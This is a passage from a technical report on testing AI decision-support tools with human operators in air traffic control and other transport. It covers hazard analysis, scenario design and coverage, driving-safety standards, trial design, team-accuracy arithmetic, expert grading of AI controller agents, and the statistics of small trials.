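| Radar sends the aircraft's speed | Software keeps the old order | Software uses another aircraft's speed | Update arrives after the departing aircraft has entered the runway |
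| Software works out the order | No change, though the gap has closed | Take-off stays in a gap that is too short | New order comes as the controller clears the take-off |
| Screen shows the order | Connection fails and the old order stays up | Number appears beside the wrong aircraft | Controller has already acted on the old order |
| Controller checks the change | Accepts it without looking | Misreads which aircraft moved | Is talking to another crew |
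| Controller instructs the pilots | Forgets to cancel the take-off | Addresses the wrong crew | Take-off has begun |

The team consisted of a human factors specialist, the design's owner, a controller and an AI developer. They also asked what happens when flying-school aircraft arrive unannounced, when one controller hands over to another during a change of order, and when the controller disagrees with the software. The answers led to new requirements, including a short briefing on the assistant at every handover. Each analysis took one to five days plus preparation. The designers welcomed the results, but nobody compared the method with another, so how often it misses hazards is unknown.

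Analysts can miss errors of duration in a timeline. For example, a controller who takes an aircraft back from a digital colleague might return it before the conflict is over. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, covers such errors because analysts check whether each control action is missing, unsafe, badly timed or out of order, or lasts too long or too short a time. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, adds causes to look for in the operator's situation: missing, delayed or unclear feedback, a mistaken idea of how the system behaves, and faulty procedures.

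STPA also looks for harm that can occur when every part works properly. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS unit and the autopilot each worked as designed, so testing either one alone would have found no fault.

Larwood and colleagues trace each failure forwards to its effects and backwards to its causes. Their example is a hypothetical AI that recommends landing sequences. An incident in December 2023 prompted the example, when a busy controller missed a chance to land a Boeing 787 sooner after its crew had declared a fuel emergency. One failure is that the controller cannot understand a recommendation. They may then follow it anyway, or ignore it and stop consulting the software. Possible causes include data at the edge of the AI's domain and a recommended order that keeps changing with tiny changes in the input. Testers can check for the second cause without a controller by varying one aircraft's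 speed by a few knots and counting how often the order changes. This is only a worked example, so Larwood and colleagues have no evidence yet that their method finds more hazards in a real project.

### Incidents and recorded traffic

Analysts in a meeting tend to imagine failures like those they already know. Incident reports widen the range, but scenario writers need to keep how the failure happened and change the other details, because operators will recognise a famous accident. For example, writers could reuse the merged radar returns that kept the warning from sounding at LaGuardia in a scenario with snowploughs and a taxiing aircraft at another airport.

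Published reports mostly describe failures that ended badly. Operators' notes on advice they rejected are often better material for scenarios, because they describe errors that somebody caught and the evidence that revealed them. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a French transport ministry paper, also stresses feedback from vehicles in service as a source of scenarios.

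Recorded traffic provides a believable background and shows how often each condition occurs. To recreate a conflict that was resolved, the scenario writer has to delete the controller's instruction and recalculate where the aircraft would have flown without it.

### From words to exact values

Till Menzel, Gerrit Bagschik and Markus Maurer proposed three levels of detail for automated driving scenarios in 2018, and testers now use them widely. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, a logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, and a concrete scenario sets every value so that a simulator can run it. The example uses the head-on conflict from the time budget.

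| Level | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Functional | Two aircraft approach head-on at the same height. The software detects the conflict late, while the controller is talking to another crew |
| Logical | Each aircraft flies at 400–480 knots; they are 15–40 nautical miles apart at the alert; the radio call has 0–20 seconds left |
| Concrete | Both fly at 450 knots; 28 miles apart; 20 seconds left |

The time budget shows which values are worth running. At 450 knots each, the aircraft close one mile every four seconds. They must begin their turns 14 seconds before they are 10 miles apart, and the steps from noticing the advice to starting the turn take 35 seconds:

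time to spare = 4 × (miles apart at the alert − 10) − 14 − 35 − seconds left in the call

At 28 miles with a 20-second call, the controller has three seconds to spare, so the scenario is a hard but fair test. At 20 miles, nobody could succeed even without the call, so the scenario is evidence against the design and would be unfair for grading a controller. At 40 miles with no call, the controller has 71 seconds to spare, and most controllers will pass.

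A concrete scenario also needs a written test case. BSI's *Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the British edition of the international standard ISO 34505, lists what a test case must contain, including an identifier, objective, inputs, steps and expected results. When an operator takes part, the writer should also record the latest moment to act, every acceptable response, and the evidence that would let the operator notice the error, because without that evidence the operator could notice it only by luck.

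### A catalogue of AI errors

The AI's behaviour is one of the events in a scenario, so writers have to choose it as deliberately as they choose the weather. The examples are illustrations.

| Error | Example | Evidence the operator has |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazard | Software watching a level crossing does not flag a lorry stuck on the track | The camera picture |
| False alarm | A road tunnel system reports a stopped car where there is only a reflection | Traffic flows normally through the spot |
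| Late advice | A conflict adviser recommends a turn with three seconds to spare | The aircraft on the radar display |
| Plausible but wrong advice | A ship's adviser suggests a turn that clears a ferry but leads towards a shoal | Depths on the chart |
| Stale data | A dispatcher's route plan uses a list of road closures from six hours ago | The time printed beside the list |
| Operation outside the domain | A rail rescheduler built for two tracks proposes an order while one track is closed | The notice of engineering works |
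| Disagreement with another system | The crew's tablet recommends one airport and the airline's planning software another | The two systems show different fuel figures |
| Loss of the AI | The program that sorts robotaxis' requests by urgency stops, leaving 40 unsorted | The sorting marks disappear |

Stale data and operation outside the domain usually appear to the operator as a wrong recommendation or a missing warning. They still need their own scenarios because they require a different response. A controller who finds one bad recommendation can reject it and carry on, but one who finds that the altitude data have frozen should stop using every recommendation that depends on altitude.

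Testers can create an error by changing either the data going into the software or the advice coming out. Changing the input usually makes the error more plausible, because the software then produces its own reasons and confidence figure for it. Changing the output gives exact control over timing, but an instructor who types in a bad recommendation may attach reasons that the system would never give. The best source of errors is a collection of mistakes the system has made on recorded traffic.

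Scenarios for loss of the AI should come in two versions. In one, the screen goes blank and the failure is obvious. In the other, the screen freezes and keeps showing the last good advice, which is much closer to what happened on the Royal Majesty.

### What 30 scenarios can cover

A control centre wants to test a conflict adviser in five types of weather, at four traffic loads, with six AI behaviours and three staffing states:

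5 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 360 combinations

Running all 360 scenarios once takes 180 hours at half an hour each. Pairwise coverage takes less time, because it only requires every value of one condition to appear with every value of each other condition in at least one scenario. There are 119 such pairs. The 6 AI behaviours and 5 weather types alone make 30 pairs, and a scenario can contain only one of those 30, so the set needs at least 30 scenarios. The following arrangement shows that 30 are enough. Each cell is one scenario, with its traffic load and staffing.

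| AI behaviour | Clear | Strong wind | Fog | Thunderstorms | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Light, full | Moderate, handover | Heavy, one short | Peak, one short | Moderate, full |
| Missed hazard | Moderate, one short | Heavy, full | Peak, full | Moderate, handover | Light, one short |
| False alarm | Heavy, handover | Peak, one short | Moderate, one short | Light, full | Moderate, full |
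| Late advice | Peak, full | Moderate, full | Light, handover | Moderate, one short | Heavy, one short |
| Wrong advice | Moderate, one short | Light, one short | Moderate, full | Heavy, full | Peak, handover |
| AI lost | Light, full | Moderate, handover | Heavy, one short | Peak, one short | Moderate, full |

Pairwise testing has a good record with ordinary software. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2004 that single values or pairs of values triggered between about 70% and 97% of the failures in four kinds of software. Accidents that involve operators more often result from several conditions at once, as the Überlingen collision did.

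The 30 scenarios cover only 30 of the 120 combinations of weather, AI behaviour and traffic. In thunderstorms, for example, wrong advice appears only in heavy traffic with full staffing. If controllers accept wrong advice only at peak traffic during a storm, testers will not find out. Covering every combination of three conditions would take at least 120 scenarios. Adding only the few that experienced controllers fear most would take less work.

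The grid also leaves out sequences of events, such as a false alarm ten minutes before a real one or an AI failure after three hours of perfect advice. Writers have to add these by hand.

Another problem is that the AI misbehaves in 25 of the 30 scenarios, so operators would soon expect it. If each half-hour scenario contains 20 recommendations and at most one error, the error rate falls to 25 in 600, or about 4%. That is still far above the rate operators would see at work, but low enough that checking every recommendation takes some discipline. One run by one operator shows little, so a trial has to repeat each scenario with enough people.

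### Rare severe cases and automated search

A scenario's importance depends on how often it occurs and how often it ends badly:

expected failures a year = times the situation occurs a year × share of cases the operator fails to recover

Suppose a routine conflict occurs 1,000 times a year and controllers fail in one case out of 10,000. That gives 0.1 failures a year. If the AI is lost completely at peak traffic once in ten years, and controllers fail half the time when it happens, that adds 0.05 failures a year. The loss of the AI is 10,000 times less frequent than the routine conflict but causes half as many expected failures, before counting how many aircraft are involved. Scenario writers should therefore list the worst outcomes and work backwards to the events that could cause them, even if those events are not in the grid.

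Computers can look for hard cases that nobody thought of. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed ways of finding critical scenarios for automated driving and describe the number of possible scenarios as virtually infinite. Random sampling is slow. If one combination of values in 1,000 leads to failure, testers need about 3,000 random runs for a 95% chance of finding one. A search program instead runs a batch of scenarios, keeps those with the smallest safety margin, alters them and tries again. In the head-on example, it would soon raise each aircraft's speed to 480 knots, turning the three seconds to spare into a shortfall of about two. In *Can AI Generate more Comprehensive Test Scenarios?*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 31 studies of scenario generation for automated driving, published over a decade.

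These methods suit self-driving vehicles, whose simulators can run thousands of times overnight. Real controllers cannot repeat scenarios that often, so the search has to use a simulated controller with measured reaction times. This simulation does not model boredom or the effect of persuasive bad advice, so the search will find scenarios with too little time to react more readily than scenarios where bad advice is convincing. Testers can partly make up for this by asking experienced operators to invent situations that would fool a colleague.

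Search also needs a number to minimise, and a single number can't always measure good work. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British air traffic company NATS teaches controllers to keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. A controller who holds two aircraft exactly 5 miles apart while relying on a later turn gets a perfect score for distance but a poor one from an instructor. Carvell and colleagues conclude that judging control work needs human assessors and that scenario generation as used for automated driving is not sufficient. For an operator working with an AI, the practical course is to let the program propose hard scenarios and have instructors choose among them and judge the results.

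### What the road-vehicle standards contribute

Road vehicles have the most developed rules for scenario testing. ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard, provides a process for evaluating the safety of automated driving systems. It groups critical scenarios by whether the disturbance comes from poor perception, the behaviour of other traffic, or trouble controlling the vehicle. A manufacturer then tests the cases that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Air traffic or rail testers could use the same criteria to discard implausible scenarios from an automated search. But the standard covers only motorway-type roads and excludes misuse and the human-machine interface.

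ISO 21448, also from 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and testing aims to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous. The recommendation to divert to Hanover is this kind of hazard, because the software worked as designed but had no data on other flights. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, including by drivers who share the driving with an assistance system, which makes it the more useful of the two standards for decision support. However, it gives little guidance on measuring whether a person noticed bad advice.

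On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. Regulation No. 185 takes effect in January 2027, according to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Foretellix sells tools for scenario testing, but it quotes the clauses. Manufacturers must document how they identify scenarios, include normal, critical and failure situations, and set measures and targets for covering the operational domain and its boundaries. Assessors look at simulation, test track and road results together.

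The rules set few fixed pass marks and rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service, according to session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This accommodates very different vehicles, but it also lets the manufacturer propose its own target for test coverage. Draft guidance in the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) measures coverage by operating environment, driving skills, scenario type and road rules together, because no single measure is enough. Under another draft, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, assessors could run their own confirmatory tests inside, at the edge of or outside the system's operating domain.

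These rules cover people mainly at handover. Some vehicles need a "fallback user" who can take over, and the system must check that this person is ready or bring the vehicle to a safe condition. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on testing this fallback, under which manufacturers should justify their choice and number of scenarios. It removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample, although people's reactions to a handover vary widely.

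Other gaps remained in October 2026. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed that a user must respond appropriately before the system hands over control. Britain grouped the forms of remote support and suggested possible requirements for what a vehicle does when expected help does not come, as GlobalAutoRegs records. San Francisco's power cut would be a natural scenario for testing such a rule.

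The new framework does not cover assisted driving, in which the person remains the driver. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assisted driving, and the driver is expected to be in control at all times. Neither regulation was written for a controller or dispatcher who receives advice. Designers of decision support can adopt the documented method, the coverage targets and the tests at the boundary. They have to add the operator's workload, the evidence shown on the screen and the time left to refuse the advice, and they have to judge each run by whether the operator could change the outcome.

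### How a scenario set goes wrong

Developers who write all the scenarios tend to test what their software already considers. The team behind a tool that advises on diversions would vary the weather, fuel and runway, and might never think of an airport that is filling up. Operators, instructors and people from another company should write a good share of the scenarios.

Two teams working separately can also estimate how much both have missed. Suppose one finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. If the teams really worked independently, the estimate is

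total hazards ≈ 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The two teams have found 50 hazards between them, so about ten remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both teams are likely to overlook the same obscure hazards.

A set of scenarios also loses its value once the people being tested know it. NATS gives trainees about 30 simulator exercises for practice and keeps the examination exercises hidden. Carvell and colleagues applied the same rule to AI agents, which can run the practice exercises freely but have no access to the examination. Test scenarios for decision support need to be hidden from both trainees and manufacturers, because a trainee can memorise a published scenario and a manufacturer can tune its software to it.

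Publishing the functional scenarios does little harm if the concrete values stay secret. Testers can draw new values from the logical ranges for each session, change the call signs and rotate the traffic picture. They can also check for leaks by comparing results on familiar scenarios with results on new ones that are equally hard. If staff catch 90% of errors in the familiar scenarios and 60% in the new ones, the higher score partly reflects memory.

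A set of scenarios is most misleading when the AI is always right. An operator who accepts every recommendation without checking gets full marks, and the system appears to make people faster with no loss of accuracy. Adding a few wrong recommendations does not fix this if testers report only an average score. If four of 40 recommendations are wrong, the same operator still scores 90%, so testers should report separately how operators did on those four, where this operator scores zero.

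## Running trials with operators and reading the results

In a human-in-the-loop trial, real operators work with the system in a simulator while researchers measure how they perform. The trial can show whether operators catch wrong advice planted in the scenarios, and whether they would have done better without any advice. Trials take staff off the roster, so they are usually small, and a small trial can easily give a reassuring result by chance.

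### Designing the trial

Participants should be licensed for the job and currently doing it. Engineers and students are easier to recruit, but they cannot show how an operator with 15 years of habits will use a new screen. The group should also include recently qualified staff and, since volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, people who dislike the idea of the tool.

Every trial needs a baseline without the AI. If controllers accept a bad recommendation in 40% of cases, that figure alone does not show that the AI caused the mistakes, since they might have mishandled the same conflicts unaided. A fair comparison gives each conflict to some controllers without the AI, to others with correct advice and to the rest with wrong advice. The plan below illustrates this with 24 controllers and 12 test conflicts hidden in ordinary traffic.

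| Controllers | Conflicts 1–4 | Conflicts 5–8 | Conflicts 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight | No adviser | Right advice | Wrong advice |
| Second eight | Right advice | Wrong advice | No adviser |
| Third eight | Wrong advice | No adviser | Right advice |

Every conflict appears in all three conditions (no advice, right advice and wrong advice), so a hard conflict doesn't make one condition look worse than the others. Every controller also works in all three. If controllers resolve 90% of the conflicts unaided, 97% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice, then right advice raises the rate by seven percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. With 20 recommendations and one error in each half-hour run, a controller needs four runs with the adviser and perhaps two without it, or three hours in all.

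The order of right and wrong advice should be random, and nobody who talks to the participants during a run should know it. Otherwise, someone playing a pilot could reveal that the advice was wrong by hesitating before repeating a bad instruction. Like staff in service, participants should hear that the software is sometimes wrong, but not how often or when.

Researchers should report responses to the aid's first error separately. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who had only heard a warning were far more likely to overlook the first fault the aid missed than the second. Each participant can encounter only one first error, however long the trial lasts.

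Participants need to practise with a tool before the trial measures their performance. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British controllers, found that their existing tools are not dependable in all circumstances. Controllers still work safely because they have learned, from daily use and from colleagues, where each tool is reliable and how to work around it when it is not. Participants who first use a tool on the day of the trial have none of this knowledge. CODA's four controllers, for example, were still learning the system during the trial, according to Bonelli. One workable rule is to continue practice until each controller stops getting faster at handling routine recommendations. Practice should also match the training that staff will receive, including the exercises with wrong advice, or the results will not represent those staff.

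### What to measure

Good task results do not prove that people and software work well together. Veyrié and colleagues recommend also measuring the operator's state, such as workload and situation awareness, and teamwork, such as how well the operator and software divide the roles.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Conflicts resolved, closest distance between aircraft, delay | A lucky escape counts the same as a sound plan |
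| Reliance | Share of wrong advice accepted and share of right advice rejected | Either figure alone rewards accepting or rejecting everything |
| Time to intervene | Seconds from the first visible sign of an error to the operator's action | Operators who never act drop out of the average |
| Workload | Ratings during and after each run | A low score may mean that the operator has stopped checking |
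| Situation awareness | Answers to questions about the traffic | The questions teach operators what to watch |

Suppose eight of ten controllers reject a wrong turn after 15 seconds on average, and the other two accept it. An "average time to intervene of 15 seconds" is correct but leaves out both failures. A better measure is the share of controllers who acted while action would still work. Designers can also use the recordings to replace assumed values in the time budget, such as "5 seconds to notice", with measured ones. They should use slow responses, such as the time within which 95 of 100 controllers have acted, because a budget based on the median response would be too short for half of them.

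Many researchers measure workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which participants rate six aspects of a run, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. It takes little effort to use, but a controller rating a half-hour run afterwards can understate two very bad minutes. Asking for a workload rating from one to five every few minutes during the run catches such peaks but briefly interrupts the controller.

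Endsley's method measures situation awareness by freezing the simulation without notice, blanking the screens and asking questions. A controller might have to say which aircraft are climbing, which two are converging and where those two will be in three minutes. These questions test perception, comprehension and projection, in that order. If controllers answer the first question well but do worse on the last with the adviser than without it, they have probably left the predicting to the software and will struggle when it fails. Freezes disturb reaction times, so they belong in separate runs from those that measure reaction times.

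A trial like this produces dozens of comparisons. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, about one will look like a real effect by chance. Before the first run, researchers should therefore name the one or two measures they will use to answer the question and the results that would make them change the design.

### The European process for air traffic management

SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, has a standard way of deciding which human questions a project must answer and what evidence will answer them. It is called the human performance assessment process, and one of the aims that SESAR set for the work was to keep people's roles and tasks within human capabilities and limitations. Biede and Pelchen-Medwed (2017), in *Effectiveness of the application of the Human Performance Assessment Process*, describe its four steps:

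1. Assessors study the proposed way of working and agree on their assumptions.
2. They identify how it will affect people, rank the issues and write an assessment plan.
3. They run the planned activities, such as simulations, workshops and task analyses, and turn the results into recommendations.
4. They collect the findings in a report and feed the requirements back into the design.

The second step uses a tree of claims in four groups, which the process calls arguments. Each claim has a defined type of supporting evidence. The first claim in the table follows the wording of the process, and the other entries are an illustration for the conflict adviser.

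| Group | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human roles | Controllers can do their tasks in normal, abnormal and degraded operation | Runs at peak traffic in which the adviser stops |
| Human and system | Controllers recognise wrong advice in time | Share of planted errors rejected before the latest moment to act |
| Teams and communication | The next controller learns what the adviser got wrong | Questions to the incoming controller after a handover |
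| Transition | Training and staffing are sufficient | Practice time until performance levels off |

A claim with no evidence stays on the list as a gap, and assessors log every issue and track it until they can close it. Without the list, a team can run an impressive simulation at normal workload and forget that nobody has tried a handover.

The process has worked less well in practice. Biede and Pelchen-Medwed reviewed 32 areas of SESAR's first phase, which ended in 2016. The process should have applied in 21 of them, but projects used it in 13. Some projects had no specialists available, and others received the guidance late. At the last research stage before industrial development, projects should have closed most issues, but they had closed 30% on average, ranging from 0 to 64%. Biede and Pelchen-Medwed think it may be acceptable to continue with open issues if the organisation that installs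 the system makes its own assessment. They also warn that projects may follow the process only to show that they have done so.

That local assessment is often missing. EGHD (2022), a paper from an expert group on the human side of European air traffic management, reports that the process is now mandatory in SESAR's third phase, but air traffic control providers make only limited use of human factors work. Seven of the group's 11 case studies ran into human performance problems during deployment. The paper also quotes a EUROCONTROL estimate that a problem costing €1 to fix in design can cost up to €60 in development and €100 after the system enters service.

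The process dates from before controllers used machine learning. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, propose a broader version for AI, with a seven-step cycle that teams repeat as the design matures. Assessors rate critical scenarios as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in ten areas, including safety, human factors, security and liability, then weigh the ratings against one another. Stroeve and colleagues tried the framework on the HAIKU assistant that suggests a runway sequence. Their findings are qualitative because, they note, AI for cockpits and control rooms is still in research and development. The framework does not yet cover systems that keep adapting or generative AI, including conversational assistants.

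### When the operator and the AI do worse than the AI alone

Once a trial has measured how often operators accept right advice and correct wrong advice, the two figures combine into a single estimate of how often the team is right:

team accuracy = AI accuracy × share of right advice accepted + (1 − AI accuracy) × share of wrong advice corrected

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and operators accept 98% of its right advice and correct 30% of its wrong advice. (These figures are illustrations.) The result is

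0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.931 + 0.015 = 94.6%

so the team does slightly worse than the AI does by itself. In 1,000 recommendations, 950 are right and operators spoil 19 of those by rejecting them. Another 50 are wrong, and operators rescue 15. To break even, they would have to correct 19 of the 50, or 38%.

The calculation assumes that rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong decision and that correcting wrong advice always leads to a right one. It also treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that the two rates are the same in easy and hard cases. The first assumption understates the team's accuracy in air traffic control, where a conflict often has several safe solutions. If half of the needless rejections end in another good solution, the team is right 95.6% of the time, more often than the AI. Errors also differ in seriousness. If the 19 spoiled cases are delays and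 the 15 rescued ones would have been losses of separation, the operator is well worth having even though the team is right only 94.6% of the time.

Rejecting correct advice matters more as the AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time and operators reject 2% of its correct recommendations, they introduce about 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, while the AI makes only 10. Even if operators corrected all 10, the results would be worse than if they had followed the AI every time.

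The correction rate may not stay at 30% when the AI improves. According to Harvard's D3, a business research institute, recruiters in an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua checked more when their AI was visibly poor, while those with better AI worked faster and delegated more. Suppose the AI's accuracy improves from 95% to 97%, and operators then correct only 10% of its errors. The AI's errors fall by 40%, from 50 to 30 in 1,000, but uncorrected errors fall only from 35 to 27. A manufacturer that improves its software therefore cannot assume that the correction rate from an earlier trial still applies.

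Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found similar results when they pooled 106 experiments in 2024. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. A trial therefore needs to measure the accuracy of the operator alone, the AI alone and the two together.

### The Ohio State study of nurses and AI

One of the largest experiments on this question comes from medicine. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published it in June 2025 and describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a ten-point scale. Good performance meant high concern for patients who turned out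 to need emergency care and low concern for the others.

Participants worked under four conditions:

- a display of the patient's data with no AI
- the display with the AI's predicted percentage risk of an emergency
- the display with AI notes that marked the relevant data
- the display with both the prediction and the notes

The algorithm did well on some of the ten cases, was mediocre on others and was badly wrong on others. Participants did 53–67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other cases unaided. If they had rated emergencies four points higher than other cases without AI, a 100% decline would leave no difference, and a 120% decline would mean they worried slightly more about the patients who were fine.

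The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that the nurses handled easily without it. They could in principle have corrected its errors, but they followed the misleading predictions and got those cases wrong. Follow-up analysis suggested that they did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong, and Morey and colleagues do not think they had stopped trying. The notes made little difference when the prediction was also on the screen, even though they sometimes marked data that contradicted it. Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

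Morey and colleagues conclude that, before deployment, organisations should at minimum evaluate people and algorithm together, and do so with the algorithm performing well, moderately and poorly (summarised in Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025). They call their method Joint Activity Testing. In their study, separate tests would have wrongly suggested that people and algorithm complemented each other. Averaging the results would also have hidden the problem, just as an average score hides an operator who never checks.

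Morey and colleagues also argue that fixing each failure found in a test is not enough, because every test misses some failures and a fix can create new ones. Trials should therefore test whether operators can recover from errors nobody predicted. They acknowledge that this is slower and more expensive than running software against a benchmark.

The study was large enough to make its main result convincing for nursing students, but only 12 participants were licensed, so it gives much weaker evidence about practising nurses and no direct evidence about controllers or pilots. Participants rated finished cases on a screen. They could not ask a colleague, look at the patient or wait ten minutes to see what happened, and nobody came to harm if they were wrong. Ten cases are too few to show the effects of a year's use.

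The closest match in transport is the remote supervisor who uses on-screen data to sort requests from many vehicles. A controller with a full view of the traffic, or a crew with an hour to plan a diversion, has more ways to notice an error. The 32-pilot diversion study still found an effect in the same direction among licensed staff. Transport organisations should borrow the test method and measure the size of the effect themselves. Morey and colleagues found that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from the AI's mistakes, so recruiting only senior staff for a trial is no safeguard.

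### Grading AI on the British controllers' course

The outcome measure in a trial can be too lenient. Carvell and colleagues showed this when they gave two AI agents exams from the basic course NATS uses to train new controllers. The agents worked alone, so the exams didn't test teamwork or oversight, but the grading method is useful for trials with people.

NATS assesses 39 of the course's objectives through practical work, in six areas: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. After 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, Carvell and colleagues dropped communication and human factors. Each agent sat three 30-minute exams that its developers had not seen, in a simulated copy of the course's fictional airspace. An instructor watched each run, graded each area on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A certified assessor then read all the reports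 and decided whether each area was satisfactory. Candidates must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

Both agents were prototypes. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches mathematically for the best set of flight paths.

| Agent and date | Areas passed | Areas failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
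| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

In January, Hawk failed coordination because some aircraft left the sector at the wrong height. Its developers changed the rules, and in August every aircraft reached its agreed level. The improvement may be partly specific to the exam, because Hawk seems to have taken the same three exercises again after its developers read the reports on its first attempt.

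#### Why no loss of separation was not enough

Both agents kept aircraft far enough apart but still failed on safety. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the height of another that will cross its path. A controller can clear it to climb the whole way and plan to turn it later, or stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed. Both plans may keep the aircraft well apart, but only the second remains safe if the next radio call is lost, as the words "pass behind that" were near Reagan National Airport.

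NATS teaches the second way of working. The assessor noted that Hawk gave one unsafe instruction and failed to ensure separation six times, and that Falcon failed to ensure safety in multiple situations. A program that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect score.

This is the main support for Carvell and colleagues' view that generated scenarios alone are not enough and qualified people have to judge the work. Their results are good evidence against the simplest scores but do not rule out every score, because a program could project every aircraft's path, assuming no further instructions, and count the conflicts. The team plans to develop better numerical measures and check them against instructors' judgements.

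Expert instructors only partly agree when they score the same runs. Carvell and colleagues tested this separately with recordings of 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors scored each run independently. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would mean that they put the runs in the same order and 0 that their orders were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. This adds little to the average correlation, since with seven raters a W of 0.64 implies an average correlation of 0.58.

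Agreement between instructors was far better than chance and about as good for agents as for trainees, but it was only moderate, so one instructor's grade is an uncertain measure. By a standard formula, averaging three instructors' grades would raise the reliability from about 0.59 to 0.81. But each added instructor takes more staff time, and seven instructors watching 19 half-hour runs need more than 66 hours in total.

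*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a platform that combines testing across many generated scenarios with detailed judgement by instructors. It varies the traffic, weather and conflict shapes in the scenarios and calculates scores automatically. Qualified controllers can also watch an agent, question it, intervene and replay the run. For decision support, researchers could mix recordings of controllers working with and without the adviser and ask instructors to grade them without knowing which are which.

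### What 30 runs without a miss can prove

Suppose 30 controllers each face one wrong recommendation and all of them reject it. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect result one time in 20 is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

So the trial is compatible with controllers who miss almost one error in ten. To show with the same 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the trial needs

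n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 299

cases with no misses. A single miss raises the number to about 470. Good performance is no guarantee of passing either. If controllers truly miss only one error in 200, twice as good as required, they will get through 299 cases without a miss just 22% of the time.

All this assumes that the cases are independent, which repeated runs by one person are not. Ten controllers with 30 wrong recommendations each produce 300 results. But imagine that one controller in 20 accepts everything and the rest catch everything. The true miss rate is 5%, yet about 60% of ten-person trials would include nobody who accepts everything, and would record no misses at all. For less extreme differences between people, statisticians use

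effective number of cases = total cases ÷ (1 + (cases per person − 1) × correlation)

where the correlation shows how alike one person's results are. With a correlation of 0.2 (an illustration), the 300 results are worth about 44 independent ones, and the miss rate could be as high as 6.6%. More participants help much more than more runs for each.

Few control centres employ 300 controllers, so a trial can rarely prove a miss rate below 1%. It can find large problems and compare designs, though a reliable comparison takes more people than most studies have. Researchers need about 80 controllers per display to reliably detect that a new display cuts accepted errors from 40% to 20%, if each controller meets one error. The 32-pilot study had eight pilots per version. A safety case should therefore use a miss rate that the trial can support, such as 10%, and show that the rest of the system can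 tolerate it.

### Simulator realism and knowing about the test

A simulator that moves aircraft wrongly can add unintended conflicts to a scenario or remove intended ones. Carvell and colleagues checked their simulator by replaying trainees' recorded instructions and comparing the flight paths with those from the college's own simulator. The average error was 0.17–0.26 nautical miles sideways and 10–37 feet in height. They accepted errors of up to 2.5 miles sideways and 500 feet in height, which instructors thought unlikely to change the conflicts. Between 92% and 100% of aircraft stayed within these limits, depending on the exam, and the team examined the rest by hand. An operating organisation could run the same check against radar recordings of its own airspace.

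Trials need more than realistic flight paths. Simulators often leave out busy radio channels, pilots who misunderstand and colleagues who interrupt, all of which take attention away from checking the software. *AIRHILT* (2025) offers an open simulation environment that combines radio communications, tower and aircraft cameras and position data for trials with pilots and controllers. Simulators like this cost more to run but are more likely to reveal what people miss when they are busy.

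Participants also know they are being watched and expect trouble, so they check more than they would on a quiet shift. Suppose controllers catch 90% of the errors in the recommendations they check and none in the rest. If they check 80% of recommendations in the simulator and 30% at work, they will catch 72% of errors in the trial and 27% in service. Asking participants afterwards how many errors they expected helps researchers judge how suspicious they were. Long runs of correct advice bring checking closer to normal levels, because attention drops as the session goes on. Neither fully removes the effect, so catch rates from a simulator are best treated as upper estimates.

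### Reliance that changes with exposure

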